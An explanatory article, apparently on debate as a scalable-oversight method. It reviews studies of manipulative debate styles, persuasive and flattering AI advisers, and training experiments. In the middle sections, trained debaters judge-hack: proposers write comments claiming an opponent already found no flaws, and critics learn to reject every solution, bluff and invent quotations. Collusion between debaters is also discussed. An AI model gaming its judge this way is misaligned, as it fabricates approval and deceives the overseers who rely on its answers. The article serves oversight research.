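| Anchoring | Placed information so that an early impression would dominate | 9.2 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as false dilemmas | 7.1 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal language that added nothing | 7.2 |
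| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length | 11.1 |

They applied each style to the true side and to the false side, in two versions each. Including the four plain debates, this made 68 debates in total.

Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit. They chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker used one of the styles, and 50% of the time when the second speaker did. Overall, the styles moved verdicts towards the side that used them by about half of that difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

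No single style had a statistically significant effect, and the experiment was too small to rank the styles. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so the verbosity result does not show the effect of length alone.

The 8.6-point estimate probably overstates what jargon or padding achieves in a typical debate, because Liu and colleagues selected rewritten debates that had swayed AI judges. Six AI models judged each rewritten debate and its plain version. The researchers kept the rewritten debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new one.

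The figure may still understate what a trained debater could do. Training also discards whatever fails to persuade, but it can use many more attempts and verdicts from the judge the debater actually faces. However, only one side used a manipulative style in each of these debates, and the effects might partly cancel out if both sides did.

Speaking order may have mattered more than style. People were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 41% when that accuser spoke second. This means the first speaker won 63% of the time when right and 59% when wrong, so a verdict for the first speaker was very weak evidence that the speaker was right (a likelihood ratio of about 1.07). However, each accuser kept the same position in every version of a story, so people may have favored first speakers partly because the suspects they accused looked guiltier.

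Only 30% of the participants could say afterwards which side had used a manipulative style. Those participants had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the style may have protected them, but they answered the question about style after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it.

### What sways an AI judge

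AI judges have some of the same weaknesses. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models preferred longer answers even when the extra text did not improve them. Suttle (2026) explained in *Judge Dread?*, an article for the Law Society of Ireland's Gazette, that models can also favour a particular advocate.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had four AI models act as advocates, writing arguments for both sides of 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. They showed pairs of opposing arguments to 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings. The stronger advocate in a pair won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to 90% of the time. Each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, so each would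 have won about half the time if the judges had considered only the merits of the cases.

These cases have no agreed right answer, and a stronger advocate may deserve to win because it raises better points. Suttle and Lillis tested this explanation by giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed important points, the summary should have helped them catch up, but the gap changed little. When an advocate with the summary faced a copy of itself without one, the informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, but usually by a small margin. Better points helped somewhat, but much of the stronger advocates' advantage seems to have come from presentation, which includes clear reasoning as well as rhetoric.

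Reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. All four Qwen judges also favoured the side that made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. A debater who wanted to exploit this preference would have to know which model was judging.

A judge can respond little to the quality of the advocates and still judge badly. GPT-5-nano, with minimal reasoning, responded least to advocate quality, but when given only an argument against its earlier decision, it reversed that decision 82% of the time. It was apparently easy to persuade but bad at telling a strong argument from a weak one. Suttle adds that nobody knows whether human judges are more or less persuadable than these models, because finding out would require experiments on judges.

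### Does persuasiveness favour the truth?

In July 2026, Techdirt covered *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) in an article titled *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*. In the study, each persuader exchanged messages with one person about a British policy question, with no opponent arguing the other side and no judge.

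The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The debaters wrote 54 words per message on average, compared with 294 for the AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues then used the AI that had beaten the debaters to coach them, but the AI still did better. Its advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length.

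AI systems persuade people by giving them more facts, which the psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt, sees as good news for human reasonableness. But the study found that inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had made things up.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured the advantage of being right more directly in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their fourth experiment, people answered reasoning questions, and an adviser then tried to change their minds. The researchers randomly decided which answer the adviser would defend:

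| Adviser | Persuaded people when right | Persuaded people when wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 65% | 33% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 1.2 |

Being right clearly helped the human advisers. The effect for GPT-5 fell just short of statistical significance, and the difference between the two kinds of adviser was not significant. These results suggest that a fluent adviser can be more persuasive overall while its success is weaker evidence that it is right.

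When GPT-5 defended a wrong answer, it made false statements in 96% of its conversations, and an able opponent could have attacked them. Other tactics are harder to answer. Flattery, the tactic most strongly associated with success across the experiments by Jones and colleagues, contains no factual claim to refute.

When both debaters become more persuasive, the one who is right may gain more. Khan and colleagues found this when AI judges assessed debates between stronger debaters. They also found that most of their human judges' wrong verdicts came from mistakes by the honest debater, mainly badly chosen quotations, which greater skill could correct. But their judges could rely on verified quotations, so skill at finding evidence mattered a lot.

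A debater can win without being right by manipulating the judge. Suppose the evidence favours the right answer by odds of 3 to 1, and flattering the judge multiplies a debater's odds by four. If only the dishonest debater flatters the judge, the odds become 3 to 4 and the wrong answer is ahead. If both do, the odds return to 3 to 1. Because debaters are rewarded for winning, the honest one also has a reason to flatter. This arithmetic assumes that the judge still weighs the evidence, which a judge overwhelmed by two fast debaters may not do.

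### Simple protections

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that debaters' statements should be short enough that manipulating the judge would take many statements, giving the opponent a chance to point out the attempt. Equal word limits would prevent either side from winning by volume. Irving and colleagues also proposed asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If the last few statements still swing the judge from one side to the other, the debate is not working. This test cannot detect a judge who has settled firmly on the wrong answer.

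Judges might also benefit from a checklist. Liu and colleagues suggest having them assess the evidence, the logic and each side's replies before deciding, but have not tested this. In their experiment, people who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. This does not show that directing people to physical evidence would help, because such evidence may have been clearer in the easier stories.

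Telling judges the right answers afterwards can teach them whom to trust. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI adviser had four conversations with people, then argued for a wrong answer. With feedback after each conversation, it persuaded 67% of people if it had always been right before and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But judges cannot get this feedback on the questions debate is meant to help with, because nobody knows the answers.

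### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

Irving (2025) proposes changing the rules of the debate in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The proposal assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε (epsilon), but that nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it:

1. Bob commits to a rule that marks certain questions as ones where he may overrule the judge.
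2. A check on a random sample confirms that the rule marks no more than a fraction ε of questions.
3. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever a marked question reaches the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with his own.

If Alice is dishonest and steers the debate towards the judge's blind spots, an honest Bob can correct the judge there. But a dishonest Bob can use the same power to overrule correct answers, so an honest Alice needs an argument that withstands such corrections. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has such an argument.

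For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark ten. If Alice's true claim depends on a single question, Bob marks it and wins. If it depends on a majority of 30 questions, all of which support her, Bob can reverse ten of them, but the other 20 still give her a majority. As in prover-estimator debate, some true claims lose because they have no redundant evidence.

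Bob's rule would be too long to write out, so Irving would use cross-examination, asking a saved copy of Bob about each question separately. The copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

A more serious problem is deciding which questions to count. A judge might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally face, but if trained debaters steer half their disputes into that 1%, the judge will be wrong half the time. Developers could measure errors on the questions trained debaters raise, but they would still have to assume that the judge answers nearly all of those correctly.

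In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε on questions without known answers. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time could sometimes supply better answers. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress, then lower it slightly. That would keep the system useful, but it would not show that people make that few errors.

Wei Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive if Bob could choose his rule after seeing the claim. Questions relevant to any one claim are a tiny share of all possible questions. If the 1,000 questions in the example were expanded to a million covering every subject, Bob could mark 10,000, including all 30 that Alice needs.

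### Debate before a jury

Voudouris (2026), in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, proposes having several people judge each debate. Such juries help when their members' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can amplify errors when the members share a bias.

Suppose a dishonest debater speaks second and fills a speech of ordinary length with jargon. One juror is easily impressed by jargon, another by long speeches, and a third by whoever speaks first. The jargon misleads only the first juror, who is outvoted by the other two. If jargon impressed all three, they would vote unanimously for the wrong side, and their verdict would look more trustworthy than a single juror's mistake.

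The same contrast appears in the chance that a majority of three is right:

| Jurors' errors | One juror is right | A majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with each juror usually right | 70% | 78% |
| Identical, so that all three are right or wrong together | 70% | 70% |
| A shared bias makes each juror usually wrong | 40% | 35% |

In the first row, all three jurors are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. The last row uses the same calculation with 0.4 in place of 0.7. It assumes the bias affects every juror but their votes are otherwise independent. Adding jurors widens the gap. With eleven, the majority is right about 92% of the time in the first row and 25% in the last row.

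A debater can also make the jury less reliable by changing the topic. Jurors who are right 70% of the time on ordinary questions may be right only 40% of the time on one topic, and a dishonest debater will try to move the dispute there. To win, the debater needs only two of the three jurors to share that weakness.

Choosing jurors with different weaknesses makes it harder to win without being right. Carro and colleagues found that discussion helped mixed panels of seven AI judges, but the debaters defended assigned statements. The researchers note that this measures average performance, not how a jury would do against debaters free to look for claims that exploit it. Jurors can therefore do well on ordinary test questions and still share a weakness that only debaters trained to win would find.

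## What happens when AIs are trained to win debates?

Rewarding debaters for winning can teach them to give better answers, to exploit the judge's errors, or both. Exploiting the judge's errors is called judge hacking, and it is a form of reward hacking. A proposer can do it by getting the judge to accept wrong answers, and a critic can do it by getting the judge to reject right ones.

### One training step

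In each step of debate training, the model writes a solution as proposer and replies to it as critic. A weaker judge, which stays fixed, votes several times on whether the answer is right, and the two sides split a reward of one in proportion to the votes each receives. The training algorithm then makes responses more likely if they did better than others in the same position.

Suppose the proposer writes four solutions to one problem, and they earn 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The average is 0.5, so training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. The algorithm trains the critic the same way, by comparing several critiques of a single solution, and nobody has to supply the right answer to train either one.

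Since the developer will use only the proposer's answers, the judge's accuracy can be a misleading measure of success. If the proposer gets every problem wrong, a judge that rejects everything is right every time, yet the model has learned nothing.

The proposer can also improve while the judge gets worse. Suppose half of the solutions are right, and the judge approves 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, so it is correct 70% of the time. The critic then learns to attack solutions more fiercely, and the judge approves only 30% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge is now correct 60% of the time, but right solutions are still approved more often than wrong ones, by 20 percentage points, so training continues to favour them.

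### Early experiments with hidden stories

In a 2023 progress update, the AI company Anthropic described training versions of its model Claude 2 to argue about stories that the judge could not read. Each debater wrote one speech for an assigned answer without seeing the other's. Anthropic also trained the judge, using the right answers to 1,586 questions. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the same questions without the speeches stayed at about 67%. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, so the gain seems to have come from training the judge.

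Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained copies of the small model Llama 3 8B to debate while keeping the judge fixed. Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model from 31% to 67% and made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate. Consultants also became more persuasive with training, but the judge became no better at telling when they were right. By the end of training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as at the start. The consultants' second speeches mostly repeated quotations from their first.

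Refutation contributed little to these results. The judge was right 77% of the time with debates, and 75% of the time when it read speeches from two opposed consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. It did as well when each debater gave only one speech and so could not reply.

In both experiments, each debater defended an assigned answer. The experiments could therefore show whether training helped the judge choose between two answers, but not whether it led a model to produce better answers of its own.

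### Training against a judge with no opponent

Without a critic, a proposer can learn to persuade the judge without becoming more accurate. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a Qwen3 model answer grade-school maths problems with little room to reason, judge its own answers, and train on those verdicts. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of right answers stayed at about 20%. A panel of three other models, each from a different family, accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree.

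A judge can overstate a proposer's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, which was about 80 points here. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, 84% of its answers were right before training, and after training, the judge overstated its accuracy by only 9 points. The danger is therefore greatest on problems the proposer usually gets wrong.

Zhou found a remedy that worked well on these problems, which was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposer's. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when the instructions merely told it to recompute the answer. A judge that commits first accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it cannot approve wrong answers more often than it makes errors itself. The remedy offers little protection on problems the judge cannot solve, which are the ones scalable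 oversight is meant for.

Some judges resist being fooled for longer than others. This could depend on the gap in ability between proposer and judge, or on the quality of the judge alone. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared these explanations using 12 pairings of small proposers and judges, again on grade-school maths and without a critic. For each pairing, Wang took the wrong answers that the judge would have rejected before training and estimated what share it came to accept.

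One pair of results is evidence against the gap between judge and proposer as the explanation. A judge with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) assessed a proposer with 0.5 billion, and a judge with 7 billion assessed a proposer with 1.5 billion. The first judge had the larger advantage over its proposer in both size and measured skill, so its share should have taken at least as long to reach one half. Instead, it reached one half after about 26 training steps, compared with about 90 for the second judge.

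Twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations for the hacking's speed statistically. The evidence on how far the hacking eventually goes is clearer. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up accepting fewer errors (a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 pairings). Size alone did not reliably predict the outcome. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters that faced the smaller proposer, the final share ranged from 37% for a Qwen model to 85% for an OLMo-2 model. Only one judge was smaller than its proposer, so Wang's results provide little evidence about that case, which matters most for scalable oversight.

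The answers that fooled these judges were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, the proposer had to find how many pictures three children drew in total. It correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. A critic could have exposed the mistake by redoing the addition.

### What a trained critic adds

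The best evidence that a critic helps during training comes from the August 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

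Kenton and colleagues compared three sources of reward and measured accuracy on problems outside the training set:

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Training on the true answers approximates the best result that a judge could hope to produce. The share of the possible improvement that debate achieved is

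(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

This percentage is less certain than the accuracies themselves because the denominator depends on a single run. The share would have been about 37% if that run had peaked one point higher, and about 57% if it had peaked one point lower. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%. They acknowledge this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

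Debate's larger advantage appeared after accuracy peaked. Accuracy soon began to fall without a critic, but with one it stayed near its highest level for many more training steps. Kenton and colleagues could find each peak only because they had the true answers. A developer without those answers would not know when to stop and could easily train past the peak. Comparing the peaks therefore understates how much the critic helps in practice.

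The proposer that faced no critic developed crude tricks, such as writing comments into its solutions as if the judge or an opponent had already checked them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. In one solution to a counting problem, it wrote that its opponent could find no flaws, although it had no opponent and its answer was wrong. The judge's evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

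With a critic, the proposer did not use these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty. The critic became more combative during training. At first it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because the reward had overridden those instructions. Some of its objections identified steps the proposer had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers, and these seldom won a majority of the votes.

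The reward could also override instructions to be dishonest. In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training with a critic raised it to about the usual peak. This is a mild test of whether debate can correct a dishonest model, because a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to change than one following a prompt.

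Debate training was slower. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. They scored only final answers, and a critic that finds a faulty step has not shown that the final answer is wrong, so the judge may still have to solve the problem. That removes some of the advantage that debate has in the prime-counting game, where the dispute narrows to one step.

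### The word limit

These results depended on limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with every word over the limit. The critic could still reason privately at any length. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the critic's critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. This is unsurprising, because if the critic always wins, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward and the proposer has nothing to learn from.

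Long speeches also swayed the human judges in Liu and colleagues' detective debates, but here the critic learned to use length on its own. The format also favors the critic, which can tailor its attack to the proposer's solution, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack.

The limit may keep a critic from convincing the judge of a subtle error, which may take more than 150 words to explain. Even with the limit, the critic still used bold type and capitals, and demanded that the judge reject the solution because of some catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. It was more aggressive with 150 words than with fewer, and it occasionally dominated the game, although the proposer's accuracy held up.

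An honest critic might also have trouble persuading the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when they rewarded it based on the true answers, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The critic could evidently recognise the truth, so the difficulty lay in persuading this judge, which may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from.

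### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then made the judge much weaker by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems by itself. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge even sooner. This result fits either of Wang's explanations, because weakening a judge both lowers its quality and widens the gap.

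Adding a critic helped, and with the weakened judge, letting the proposer reply to the critic helped more. With both, the weakened judge produced almost the same accuracy as the ordinary judge had with a critic alone. The ordinary judge gained nothing from the reply. Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals changed little when models only judged debates, but they were careful not to conclude that rebuttals were useless in training.

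In the debates, the critic bluffed, invented quotations and accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the proposer answered in capital letters. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it could read the proposer's reply. A false accusation may do less harm when the proposer can answer it, but Kenton and colleagues cannot fully explain why the extra round worked.

### Critics that learned to reject everything

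Another 2026 experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, included a longer version of debate that gave the critic more space. It used MATH, a standard set of competition problems, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both debaters and Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The longer version had four turns: a proposal, a critique, a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic.

With the Llama judge, proposers that faced a critic became more accurate than those that did not, though less accurate than those trained on the true answers. When the team replaced Llama with a judge as capable as the debaters, these differences disappeared, probably because that judge was already nearly always right.

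The judge's verdicts, however, got much worse after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to call every proposal inadequate in strong, emotional language, often complaining that it fell short of a complete proof. In the four-turn debates, it also learned to agree with the proposal in its first critique, when the proposer could still reply, and denounce it in its last turn, when the proposer could not. The weak judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

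The proposer's accuracy still kept rising. A right solution could do better on average than a wrong one, as in the earlier example of a judge that approves few solutions of either kind. Each version was trained only once, and the team had put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic. The gain in accuracy is therefore less certain than the change in the critic's behaviour, which appeared with both judges.

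The team suggests two changes to the rules. The critic could receive a large penalty whenever the proposer shows that an objection is spurious, or both sides could write their final statements at the same time. Neither change has been tested yet, and a trained critic might find a way around them.

### Best-of-N selection as a substitute for training

Training runs are expensive, and it is hard to tell from them which part of a debate caused the result. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies scalable oversight, used a cheaper method called best-of-N selection. Without changing the model, the researchers have it write N answers and keep the one the judge scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for answers that the judge scores highly, somewhat as a longer training run does.

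Arcadia Alignment did not have to draw new answers for each N. It collected 50 solutions to each problem and calculated how often each would win. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom in a pool of 50, the chance that it is the best of n random draws is

(k / 50)ⁿ − ((k − 1) / 50)ⁿ

The judge's favourite solution has a 2% chance of selection with one draw and about an 18% chance with ten.

The same method can make the critic stronger. Suppose the judge gives a polished wrong solution 0.9 and a plain right one 0.7. Selection without a critic favours the wrong one. Once the judge sees the critique that most lowers each solution's score, the wrong solution falls to 0.2 and the right one to 0.6, so selection favours the right one. The researchers could strengthen the proposer and the critic separately by changing the number of draws each got.

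Instances of Claude Sonnet 4.6 debated 28 problems drawn from programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, with Qwen3.6-35B as the main judge. Each problem required about 52,500 debater responses and cost roughly $500.

Without a critic, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made programming solutions more convincing but less accurate. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points, so pressure to please a judge is not always harmful. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate and countered judge hacking in programming and formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs, where giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate.

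However, choosing the most damaging of ten critiques produced no measurable improvement over using an ordinary one. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, because its estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger. A follow-up in the comments found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot by making the scores less noisy, but that picking the most damaging critique helped little, except in programming debates with a rebuttal.

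On five of the ten programming problems, stronger selection helped because it found critiques with a specific case where the program failed. In one of these problems, the task was to find how many moves, on average, a counter takes to visit all of a set of connected points when it moves between them at random. The proposer had guessed a formula. A weak critique included a calculation for three points in a row, starting from the middle, that gave 6, the same as the formula. A stronger critique included a result of 4 for the same case and a claim that the formula was wrong, which cut the judge's score for the solution from 0.59 to zero.

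The winning critique was right that the formula was wrong, but it miscalculated its example. The counter reaches one end in one move. From there it must return to the middle, and then it has an even chance of reaching the other end or going back to the end it just left. If h is the average number of moves from one end to the other, then h = 2 + h / 2, so h = 4 and the total is 5. Because the judge still reached the correct verdict, a reward based only on the verdict would have reinforced the miscalculation along with the good idea of testing a small case.

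### Does debate reduce judge hacking or make it worse?

Kenton and colleagues report that debate reduced judge hacking, while the MATH experiment found that it grew worse during debate training. The set-ups differed in several ways:

| | MATH experiment | Kenton and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen3.6-35B |
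| Method | Training | Training | Best-of-N selection |
| Length of a critique | Up to 768 tokens | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words | One to three paragraphs |
| Effect of a critic on the proposer's accuracy | Higher with the weaker judge | Higher, and stayed high for longer | Generally higher |
| Effect of improving the critic | Judge rejected more right answers | Depended on the word limit | Nothing measurable |

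Kenton and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and recognise most of the errors, so the critic had little left to learn except persuasion. They think the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues' own model still had to learn to solve the problems and find mistakes.

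The length of the critiques is at least as plausible a cause, because the critic also took over in Kenton and colleagues' own experiment when they did not limit critique length. They conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players, and the two studies agree on this. But once the critic was winning, accuracy collapsed in one experiment and kept rising in the other. Nobody has yet varied the word limit, the judge and the difficulty of the problems separately within one experiment, so the cause of the difference remains uncertain.

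The studies' results conflict more directly on whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that training the two sides together was essential. Arcadia Alignment got most of the benefit from a fixed critic. One possible reason is that best-of-N selection treats each problem separately, so it can pick an answer the judge happens to favor but cannot teach the proposer a trick that works on every problem, such as fabricating the judge's approval. A fixed critic may be good enough against best-of-N selection but fail against training that can teach such tricks.

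Tricks of that kind seem to transfer easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained proposers on only a fifth of their problems, the one that learned from the true answers did noticeably worse on new problems, while the one that learned from the judge's approval lost less of its reward. A proposer can exploit the same weakness in a judge on every problem, whereas solving many different problems takes broader mathematical skill.

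## When opposed sides agree, is the claim likely to be true?

Some disputes end without a verdict because the two sides agree. A critic may accept the proposer's answer, or rival scientists may endorse the same finding. A judge should give this agreement more weight if the same parties would rarely have agreed on a false claim.

### Two reviewers who give the same answer

Suppose a judge thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false and asks two reviewers, each of whom is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. When they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If the second reviewer makes exactly the same errors as the first, the chance stays at 80%.

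Most pairs of reviewers fall between these extremes. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the reviewers always go wrong together. In this example, correlation adds 0.16 × r both to the chance that both are right and to the chance that both are wrong:

| Correlation between errors (r) | How often the reviewers agree | Chance they are right when they agree |
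|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 82% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

The more the errors overlap, the more often the reviewers agree and the less their agreement is worth.

Agreement is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers, as long as errors are spread among the wrong ones. If there were five options and the two reviewers' errors were independent and spread evenly over the four wrong ones, they would pick the same wrong answer only 1% of the time, and an answer they agreed on would be right about 98% of the time.

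### What a concession is worth

A concession from an opponent can be stronger evidence than agreement from a neutral reviewer, because the opponent loses something by conceding. If someone who is rewarded for disputing a claim concedes it instead, they have probably looked for a good objection and failed to find one.

If an opponent concedes 60% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a concession has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.05 = 12. That raises a claim's probability from 50% to 92%, or from 20% to 75%. Endorsement by a neutral reviewer who is right 80% of the time has a ratio of only 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

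Concessions also help less when they are rare. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained almost stopped conceding, even when the solution was right. An opponent that concedes 6% of true claims and 0.5% of false ones is still 12 times as likely to concede a true claim as a false one, but if half the claims are true, the judge will see a concession in only about 3% of disputes.

The ratio is high only because the opponent so rarely concedes a false claim, and several things can change that:

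| Situation | True claims conceded | False claims conceded | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent tries hard and knows the subject | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| The opponent gives up one dispute in five out of fatigue | 68% | 24% | 2.8 |
| The opponent shares the mistake behind half of the false claims | 60% | 32.5% | 1.8 |
| The two sides have secretly agreed that the opponent will always concede | 100% | 100% | 1 |

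The third row assumes that an opponent who shares a mistake concedes the resulting false claims as often as true ones. Two copies of one AI model are in this position when they both learned the same falsehood in training. Shared interests can also keep an opponent from objecting, as with the insurer and the warehouse owner, who both had reasons to hide the faulty drain.

Rewarding each side for the other's loss removes the motive to collude within a single debate, and machines do not get tired. But debaters with shared training can still agree on a false claim, because neither can object to a mistake it does not recognise.

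### Rivals who agree on a test in advance

People seldom concede in the middle of an argument. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree first try to agree on a test, which they have to accept before they know the results. They usually design a study together and write down which results would count against each side.

A large collaboration of this kind tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is the way the parts of a system act on one another as a whole. The theory's proponents expect to find consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex.

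Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Proponents of each theory co-wrote both papers, including Stanislas Dehaene for the workspace theory and Giulio Tononi for integrated information theory.

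*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, an article on how researchers measure consciousness, summarises the study, which used three methods to record brain activity in 256 people, and reports that neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a stimulus disappeared, but the researchers did not find one. Weak instruments could not explain this, because they detected strong responses at the same prefrontal sites when the stimulus appeared, and responses in other parts of the brain when it disappeared. Integrated information theorists had predicted sustained synchronised activity within the back of the cortex, which the researchers did not find either.

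The researchers declined to name a winner, and workspace theorists published their own interpretation of the data. Still, the failed predictions were harder to dismiss because both camps had agreed on the test beforehand. If a critic had designed it alone, the theories' defenders could have called it unfair.

Rivals can also agree on a test and share a wrong assumption about it. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the study's more important lesson concerns the measurements. If both camps were wrong about what a brain signal indicates, their agreement in advance would not have revealed the mistake. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have since published a *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* in mice and non-human primates. These experiments should show whether the results depend on the species.

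### Experts and sceptics on AI risk

Adversarial collaboration is harder when no experiment can settle the question soon. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which domain experts and generalist forecasters disagreed greatly about risks to humanity. In April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risks from AI. They exchanged arguments and looked for events that would change their minds.

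The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compares two groups' forecasts of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a median forecast of 20%. The sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong track records, gave a median of 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other. The groups also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030, but they expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

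The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement could not come from a lack of information or exposure to other views, since the participants had just had plenty of both. They may instead have started from different assumptions about how easily the world changes, and two months of argument would do little to alter those assumptions.

The groups' forecasts were closer over a longer timescale. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. For a broader set of harms over that period, including large falls in population or very low well-being, the median forecasts were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

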